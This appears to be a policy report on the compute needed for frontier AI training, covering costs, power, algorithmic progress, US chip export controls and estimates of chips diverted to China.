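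The coalition's planned three million chips may be too few by the time it is ready to train a frontier model. Leicht hopes the project could deploy one about two years after launch, which would be mid-2028. If the computing power used in final training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a frontier run at that date would occupy all three million chips for eight months, and the coalition would have installed only some of them by then. At fourfold growth, the run would still take four months and leave no chips for experiments. So three million chips are enough only if growth at the frontier slows or the coalition finds much more efficient methods than the leaders have.

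No other budget this detailed seems to be public, but the companies' own spending gives a rough check. If OpenAI's spending on computing kept tripling, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 alone, more than Leicht allows for chips over four years. Growth that fast may be impossible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the whole industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and argues that the top developers will eventually be unable to grow faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic's expansion as evidence that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the largest developers plan to build far more than their profits could pay for.

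Leicht's price is for American chips, and he fears that the US government might restrict their export to such a project. Using Chinese chips instead could cost much more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s. It has an estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion and 170 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment. The capital cost works out at about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with less than $40,000 in Leicht's figures. At Horinger's cost and efficiency, matching his three million Blackwells would take about $590 billion, and the computing equipment alone would need about 16 GW.

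### Electricity and sites

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training. Training Grok 4 used 310 GWh, which at the prices above cost perhaps $25–62 million, or 5–13% of the run's total cost. A difference of that size matters to a company that can choose between countries, but a government that wants the system on its own soil can pay it. Getting a grid connection is much harder than paying for the electricity, because extra money may do little to shorten the wait.

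On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, which would have installed 8,000 of its chips in Britain at first and up to 31,000 later. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead once conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy allowed long-term investment. The article also notes that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* also suggests that wider uncertainties may have been behind the decision, and lists copyright among the regulatory complaints. The pause is therefore weak evidence that high energy prices alone can stop a project. Even at full size, Stargate UK would have had only about 1% as many chips as Leicht's coalition needs.

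The grid was more clearly to blame at Loughton, north-east of London. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* that Microsoft had agreed in 2025 to be the main customer of a 50 MW data centre there, which the British company Nscale expected to open in early 2027. Grid officials then told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s, and by October 2026 Microsoft had left. A delay of at least three years would take up most of Leicht's four-year project, and this site needed only about 1% of the power he wants.

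IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages* relays a Financial Times count of 315 British data-centre projects in the queue for grid connections. Together they have asked for 73 GW, more than the country's peak demand of about 45 GW. Some of these projects will never be built, so the queue overstates real demand, but a serious project can still end up behind speculative ones. A government could move its own project to the front, which would delay the projects it overtakes.

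A data centre can also avoid the grid for a while. xAI's site in Memphis appears to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines while training Grok 4. But such generators are scarce, and Leicht would rather spread the coalition's sites over places with spare capacity, such as the nuclear-powered French and Finnish grids, the renewable supplies of Scandinavia, Iberia and Australia, and former industrial zones in Germany. He points out that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. Voters could feel that crisis in their heating bills, however, whereas a data centre may raise those bills. The $80 billion he budgets to deal with political opposition includes subsidies for industrial electricity and payments to the regions that host the sites.

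China is in a better position because of its large electricity surplus. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's computing equipment will grow from 170 MW in November 2026 to 351 MW in early 2028. That increase alone is more than three times the power Loughton was to provide. Spare electricity also makes inefficient chips tolerable. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while an H100 with its supporting hardware needs about 1.4 kilowatts before cooling. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

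### The falling cost of a given capability

All these calculations assume that training methods stay the same, but the methods improve every year. Researchers usually measure the improvement by how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If better methods let a developer get the same result with a tenth of the operations, its compute has become ten times as effective. People often call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data.

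OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as the company's GPT-3 did in 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* derives a rate of improvement of 2–5 times a year from this and similar models.

Several published estimates are close to that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the required compute halves about every eight months (2.8 times a year), a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and an academic estimate of about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds 4–5 times a year within two generations of Meta's Llama models, though its confidence intervals run from almost no improvement to tenfold. Other estimates are much higher. *The least understood driver* gives a guess of about 10 times a year once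 all training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, estimates about 60.

The disagreement greatly changes an assessor's estimate of how many chips an actor needs. To match Grok 4 two years after its release, again in a 90-day run, an actor would need about 18,000 H100s if the computing power required falls by a factor of 3 each year, about 1,600 if it falls by a factor of 10, and about 45 if it falls by a factor of 60.

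Much of the difference comes from what each estimate measures. The MIRI estimate tracks the least computing power anyone has used to reach a given score on a benchmark index, so it includes everything that helps a follower, such as distillation. It also includes models trained to do well on the tests, which can be worse at real work than their scores suggest. The 60-fold rate depends too on the analyst's judgement of how much weight to give each capability level. For these reasons, the estimate is not a reliable basis for planning to match Grok 4 with 45 chips.

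Estimates based on older language models have other problems. They leave out most of the recent improvement in reinforcement learning, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it. Some also assume that all developers are equally good at any one time. A critic found that relaxing this assumption in one Epoch AI model could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of the original.

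Some improvements also help large projects more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Most of the gains in the study came from this change and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. At very small scales, a decade of better algorithms may have saved less than a decade of better hardware. The experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, however, so the study's estimate that efficiency improved about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 FLOP is a long extrapolation. Grok 4 used thousands of times more compute than even that.

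If the effect holds at larger scales, an actor with few chips will benefit less from new designs than the published averages suggest. Better data might help that actor more than new designs would, since a small model can also learn from good data. An assessor could reasonably use a working range of 3 to 10 times a year and check whether the conclusion changes within it.

### Catching up while the leaders keep moving

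At any of these rates, a fixed capability soon becomes affordable. But an actor doesn't catch up with the leaders this way, because they use the better methods too. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and the leaders' training compute grows fivefold. Their effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. If an actor learns every new method at once but adds no chips, its effective compute grows only threefold. The leaders' advantage therefore grows fivefold each year, and it would do so however fast methods improved.

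To catch up with fewer chips than the leading developers, an actor needs improvements that help it more than they help the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks for improvements that could make up for having a tenth as much compute. Some developers already face a gap that large. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Followers could invent better methods than the leaders, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to economise. But they lack the large amount of compute needed to test whether an idea works at scale. Copying the leaders' methods is more promising. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories produced their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth as much as o1, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. But even an immediate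 copy needs a new training run of perhaps three months, and the leaders keep working in the meantime. The leaders can also copy the follower's improvements, especially when the follower publishes its models.

Distillation is the clearest advantage followers have, because it lets them train on the output of models the leaders paid to develop. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. The article's rough estimate is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but by less than a factor of ten. Its author acknowledges that the evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that lets a poorer laboratory catch up.

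Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed a fairly steady distance behind the American ones. The article suggests that this is because the gap in total compute hasn't changed much either. This is a guess, since few companies publish their budgets. If it's right, the Chinese companies kept pace by adding chips almost as fast as the leaders did, and an actor that can't do the same would probably fall further behind.

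Distillation is much more useful to an actor with a narrow goal. When DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs, the small model scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the small model scored 49.1% and R1 scored 71.5%.

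## Which chips the actor may lawfully buy or rent

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. American export law applies when a data centre in Malaysia buys one, even if the chip has never entered the United States. Since 19 November 2026, the seller has needed an American licence unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The same law covers nearly every other leading accelerator, so an actor that wants 160,000 of them can't avoid it by choosing another supplier.

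### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive American goods. Its foreign direct product rule extends that control to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a version of the test for AI models, under which a product is subject to American law if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is too. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design software, so a similar test for chips covers TSMC's output. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a controlled chip also stays under American law after a foreign company builds it into a server.

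Whether a covered chip needs a licence depends partly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800. They also cover some slower chips with high performance for their size, because a buyer could combine many of them to reach the same total performance.

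Whether a purchase is lawful also depends on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS treats Macau the same way. Two other groups, D:1 and D:4, add most of the Middle East and some other countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the total at about 45 countries, including five that BIS added in November 2026.

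A Chinese company can't avoid the controls by taking delivery outside China. The seller needs a licence if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule therefore covers Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

BIS can also put particular organisations on its Entity List, after which American companies generally need a licence to sell them certain goods. In September 2025 it extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed ones. After trade negotiations with China, BIS suspended this extension until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). During the suspension, the list's restrictions did not apply to a listed company's subsidiary unless BIS had named it separately.

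The quickest tool is a letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain products or customers, because BIS doesn't have to publish a general rule first. Commerce used such a letter to restrict one of Nvidia's chips in 2025 and Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### From the first controls to the diffusion framework

The first broad controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which had slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the link-speed test with a measure of performance per unit of chip area, which brought the H800 under the controls. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from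 using intermediaries. BIS said these rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

The Biden administration's January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could have bought unlimited chips, while countries under arms embargoes could have expected to be refused. Every other country would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s, less than a third of the number needed to train Grok 4 in 90 days. A government could have doubled its allocation by making security commitments to the US government.

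Switzerland, Poland, India and Brazil were all in the capped group. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that an individual buyer there could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. American cloud companies could have obtained a general authorisation to build abroad only if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The framework would have kept most of the world's new computing power in the United States and friendly countries, even when buyers elsewhere were under no suspicion.

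In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, but it left the older controls on China in place. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned at the same time that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export law. A middle power that turns to Chinese chips may therefore still risk violating American law, because Huawei also relies on technology that the foreign direct product rule covers.

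### What China may buy, and what it has bought

After the 2023 rules, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It has a TPP of only about 2,400 but keeps fast memory, so it is weak for training and fairly good at running finished models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even this chip to China. By August the government had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

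Nvidia then sold few H20s, reporting only about $50 million in sales of the chip for the quarter ending in October 2025. China's internet regulator had summoned the company in July over alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The following month, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such licence applications and began judging each one separately. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's. With enough licences, a Chinese developer could therefore train a frontier system on lawfully bought chips.

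Nvidia does not seem to expect many such sales. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion* reports that the company's forecast of about $130 billion for the quarter after October 2026 includes nothing from data-centre chips sold in China. Some sales could still happen, since Nvidia may have left them out only because either government can stop them. But it would probably have included them if it expected them to be a large and dependable source of revenue.

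Beijing has its own reason to limit imports, since each foreign chip takes a sale from Huawei or another domestic designer. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. An assessor should therefore treat an American licence as permission to sell, and look separately for evidence that China will let its companies buy. Chinese customers may have to wait longer for the newest chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 Trump raised the possibility of letting them have Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, by which time newer models would have overtaken them.

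### The rule on renting

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them abroad. BIS had long advised that a company selling computing time was not exporting anything, because the chips stayed where they were. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mainly to data centres built to serve customers in China. ChinaTalk estimates that renting provided a fifth of China's computing power, which suggests it was more than a minor gap in the controls.

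The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. An interim final rule binds companies while the agency collects comments on possible changes, in this case until 19 January 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised Commerce the week before for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

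The main provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence to supply controlled chips if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule covers later changes of use. An operator whose chips are already installed needs permission before it starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it had no part in importing them.

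Chip sellers must obtain a data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the checks also cover customers from unrestricted countries who use the chips to train models for a Chinese company or to supply it with models.

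The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems" that only rank, filter or suggest products and content. An online shop or a social media company can keep renting chips for this purpose if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS, but it can't use them to generate text or images. The rule doesn't exempt foreign data centres that American companies operate. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so it may approve some large rentals.

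A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports of the products, quantities and users.

The rule also makes it harder to design a chip and have a foreign factory manufacture it. Factories and packaging companies need a licence for certain advanced chips if the designer has neither "approved" nor "authorized" status. Holland & Knight notes that companies based in Israel can't qualify as authorized designers, so this provision affects a close American partner as well as China.

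### The ninety-day period and the doubts about the law

Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that the rule leaves unclear what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no decision by the deadline.

It is also unclear which existing prohibition such an operator would break. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority to regulate the sale of computing time. BIS had supported a bill to give it such powers, which suggests it once thought it lacked them.

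BIS now also says that part of the restriction has existed since 2023. The October 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS reads this to include chips for a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. National Law Review says many companies in China and Southeast Asia may be surprised to learn that their rentals were already illegal.

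These doubts could matter in court, but a data centre may comply even if its lawyers share them. Its chips will age within a few years and it will want newer ones, so the threat of future restrictions is serious even if BIS can't punish past rentals.

China's reaction has so far been mostly verbal. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, but China's official account of the meeting didn't mention chips. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* says Beijing is relying on good relations with Trump to prevent further controls, while keeping the option to restrict critical minerals again.

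### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold equals about 758 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,832), or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s do about 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second. The table shows how long they would take to complete some of the training runs from earlier sections.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1, the South Korean model | 2 × 10^24 | 2.5 months |
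| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| California's legal threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 | 10 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 52 years |
| A frontier run of mid-2026, on trend | 2.5 × 10^27 | 260 years |

If BIS had only wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting enough chips for a frontier run, it could have set the threshold a hundred times higher. A developer could not get around the higher threshold by splitting a large run among many sites, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly to train one model, and the rule would therefore treat them as linked and count them together.

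The low threshold makes more sense as a way to control nearly all large-scale renting, including for the experiments that use most of a developer's research computing and for serving its users. Once a data centre's Chinese customers exceed the threshold, the licence requirement applies to all the controlled chips the operator orders for that site, not just the ones those customers will use. An operator with 50,000 chips might therefore turn away a Chinese customer who wants 1,000, because the contract could delay its next shipment.

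The threshold does not affect small users. Kimi K3 needs about twenty H200s to hold its parameters in memory, so a Chinese company could run more than thirty copies, or train a model like A.X K1, while staying below the threshold. The Biden framework's low-volume exception was more than twice as large as this threshold, but it applied to shipments to one buyer rather than to rented access.

More AI development will fit below the threshold as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, 758 H100s could match Grok 4 in about six months of training by mid-2027. If it falls threefold a year, the same run would still take almost six years.

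### The same law for different actors

The controls have closed China's easiest large-scale alternative to buying chips. Chinese developers can still use domestic chips, buy H200s if both governments agree, and apply for licences to rent more chips abroad. According to National Law Review, the new rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. Chinese developers might therefore be able to rent chips there, but the US government could cut off that access much more easily than access in Malaysia.

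Middle powers face different rules. Britain, Japan and Germany can currently buy advanced chips without individual licences or a national cap. Buyers in Singapore and Brazil need licences unless they are American companies or their subsidiaries. This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in countries that might want their own computing power. The United Arab Emirates needs licences for most purchases, but BIS's default is to approve them, and some listed buyers need none.

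A coalition could put its data centres in the countries with the easiest access to chips, but it couldn't be sure the access would last. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser (Greenberg Traurig, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The November rule took effect three days after its release. An ally could therefore lose the right to buy chips without a licence within days, while Leicht's coalition would need years to install its three million chips.

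Buying from another supplier would not help much, because the foreign direct product rule also covers many chips from designers outside the United States, as well as chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. A coalition would keep the chips it had already installed, so an assessor should give less weight to chips on order than to installed ones.

Russia and North Korea face the same controls as China, but without the recent concessions on particular chips. The remote-access rule does not require a licence for rentals below 12 million TPP, but separate sanctions may still prohibit them. Export controls don't stop the US government from buying chips for use in the United States, but companies have already bought or ordered most of them.

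These rules classify customers mainly by country of headquarters and ownership, so they don't fit a group without a state well. BIS can put such a group on the Entity List, but only after identifying it. For a group that wants a frontier system, the number of chips it needs is a bigger obstacle than the wording of the rules. It would need hundreds of times the threshold, and an order of that size would be hard to explain to a supplier.

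### Arguments over the controls, and the bills in Congress

BIS justifies the latest rule by the harm restricted countries could do with large amounts of computing power. Greenberg Traurig lists its main concerns as faster development of weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure, and disruption of military balances. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced AI chips*. On this view, controls on sales achieve little if companies barred from buying the chips can rent them in another country.

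Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had cost the company much of its Chinese market and pushed Chinese competitors to develop faster. Nvidia also opposed the diffusion framework, which it said would hold back innovation and growth worldwide.

The damage to Nvidia now looks modest. It reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter ending in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. While demand elsewhere is this strong, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China will probably find another buyer. The argument about Chinese competitors is stronger, because the sales Nvidia loses give Huawei customers and revenue. But Beijing has been reluctant to let companies buy the H20, which suggests that it would support domestic chips even if the United States lifted every control.

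Congress may still change the rules. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over cloud computing power, passed the House in January 2026 but has not become law. If enacted, it would remove much of the doubt about the November rule. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes other Senate proposals. One would let Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China, another would have Commerce track chips after export, and a third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

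Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November. Members of both parties support tighter controls, so the change of majority may not end these efforts, but Trump could veto a bill that limited his freedom to bargain with China over chips.

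## How many chips arrive despite the controls

Diversion means moving controlled chips to a buyer or country that the exporter had no licence to supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court records support only a small part of that number, because much smuggling goes undetected and many of the known cases are still unproven accusations.

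### What prosecutors allege and what defendants have admitted

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that sent Nvidia chips from the United States to China. Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, The Wire China notes. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had already pleaded guilty. The department says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from Hao Global as having reached China. The department also charged two other businessmen.

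The Super Micro case is much larger, but it is still an accusation. In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men connected with the Californian server maker: a senior vice president who sat on its board, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. According to the Associated Press, prosecutors allege in the indictment that two of the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. When the charges were announced, the vice president was on bail, the contractor was in custody and the sales manager was a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

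The orders were worth $2.5 billion, and prosecutors explicitly state in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China. The true amount could be well above that, since the $510 million covers only April and May 2025. Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that prosecutors think at least half of the chips got there.

In October 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that they accuse him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia components.

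Other countries have begun to prosecute chip smuggling. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 1,000 chips if each server held eight. They described a senior manager at Nvidia as the central figure, and China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports. The United States has charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

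### The Megaspeed investigation

The case of the Singapore company Megaspeed is harder to judge because nobody has charged it with anything. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces Megaspeed to a Chinese gaming and cloud company that set up an offshore unit in 2023. By 2025 Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, more than any other company in Southeast Asia, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks.

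The suspicion that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China rests largely on a gap between two counts. Bloomberg, as cited by Epoch AI, found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or in transit. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, which is separate from smuggling.

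A BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024. American officials suspected some chips had already gone to China but had no proof, according to a New York Times account relayed in *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of smuggling. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official timeline after the visit. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June its agents inspected the company with Singaporean authorities. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

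Commerce still did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The delay became a public dispute in November 2026, after press reports alleged an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Some American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised the delay, Commerce and Justice issued a joint statement defending their work.

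On 23 November the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its blacklist. These were its first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says that its business is lawful, that it complies with American export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

The listing may change little. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, thinks it will hardly affect Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips, because Commerce left out a designation that extends such a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips and BIS normally refuses licences for listed companies. Even if the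 listing does block sales, it came seventeen months after Nvidia itself had stopped supplying the company.

### From known cases to an estimate

Epoch AI estimates the number of diverted chips in two ways, once from the exporters' side and once from the Chinese market. The first estimate adds up allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undiscovered cases. Its central assumption is that reporters and authorities have found about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%. The resulting median is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

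Selling the chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise and journalists can count them. For its second estimate, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers were active in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It makes separate assumptions for 2025, when demand rose sharply after Washington restricted the H20, and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid the market. The median of this estimate is 700,000.

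The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI chose the detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to discover than smuggling. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations account for nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the public record, which would contain only about 30,000 without them.

Other published estimates are similar in size, but they are not independent of each other. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's market estimate also draws on CNAS.

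Customs records provide a better check because they don't depend on prosecutors or journalists. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the chips cost as much per unit of performance as the servers in the Super Micro case, $3 billion would have bought about 170,000 H100-equivalents, all shipped through one country. Customs statistics also often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is evidence of a large trade but doesn't establish its size.

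The Grok 4 training run of 2025 would have needed about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted chips is enough for four such runs at once, and its lower bound is enough for almost two. The shipments that the Super Micro indictment explicitly says reached China would supply less than a fifth of one run, and Hao Global's 1,776 chips would supply about 1%. If the trend in training compute held, a frontier run in mid-2026 would have needed more chips than Epoch AI's median estimate.

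### Rented capacity and China's total

Chinese companies also use many chips that never enter China. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training in Southeast Asia, while DeepSeek could rely on chips it had stockpiled in China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that Chinese companies are probably renting chips in the United States too, but prefer other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on US soil. Very little is known about the US rentals. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's computing power by more than 60%.

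In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up lawful imports, diverted chips, domestic production and rented capacity, and reached a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second analyst at ChinaTalk started from the work that Chinese companies do with their chips and reached 2.8 million. The two did not compare numbers until they had finished, but the second analyst says that the second method involved more guessing and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

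In ChinaTalk's April count, rented chips made up more than a third of the total. In its newer model, the share is a fifth, but the drop comes from a change of method, so it doesn't show that Chinese companies rented less. Among chips suitable for training the most advanced models, ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

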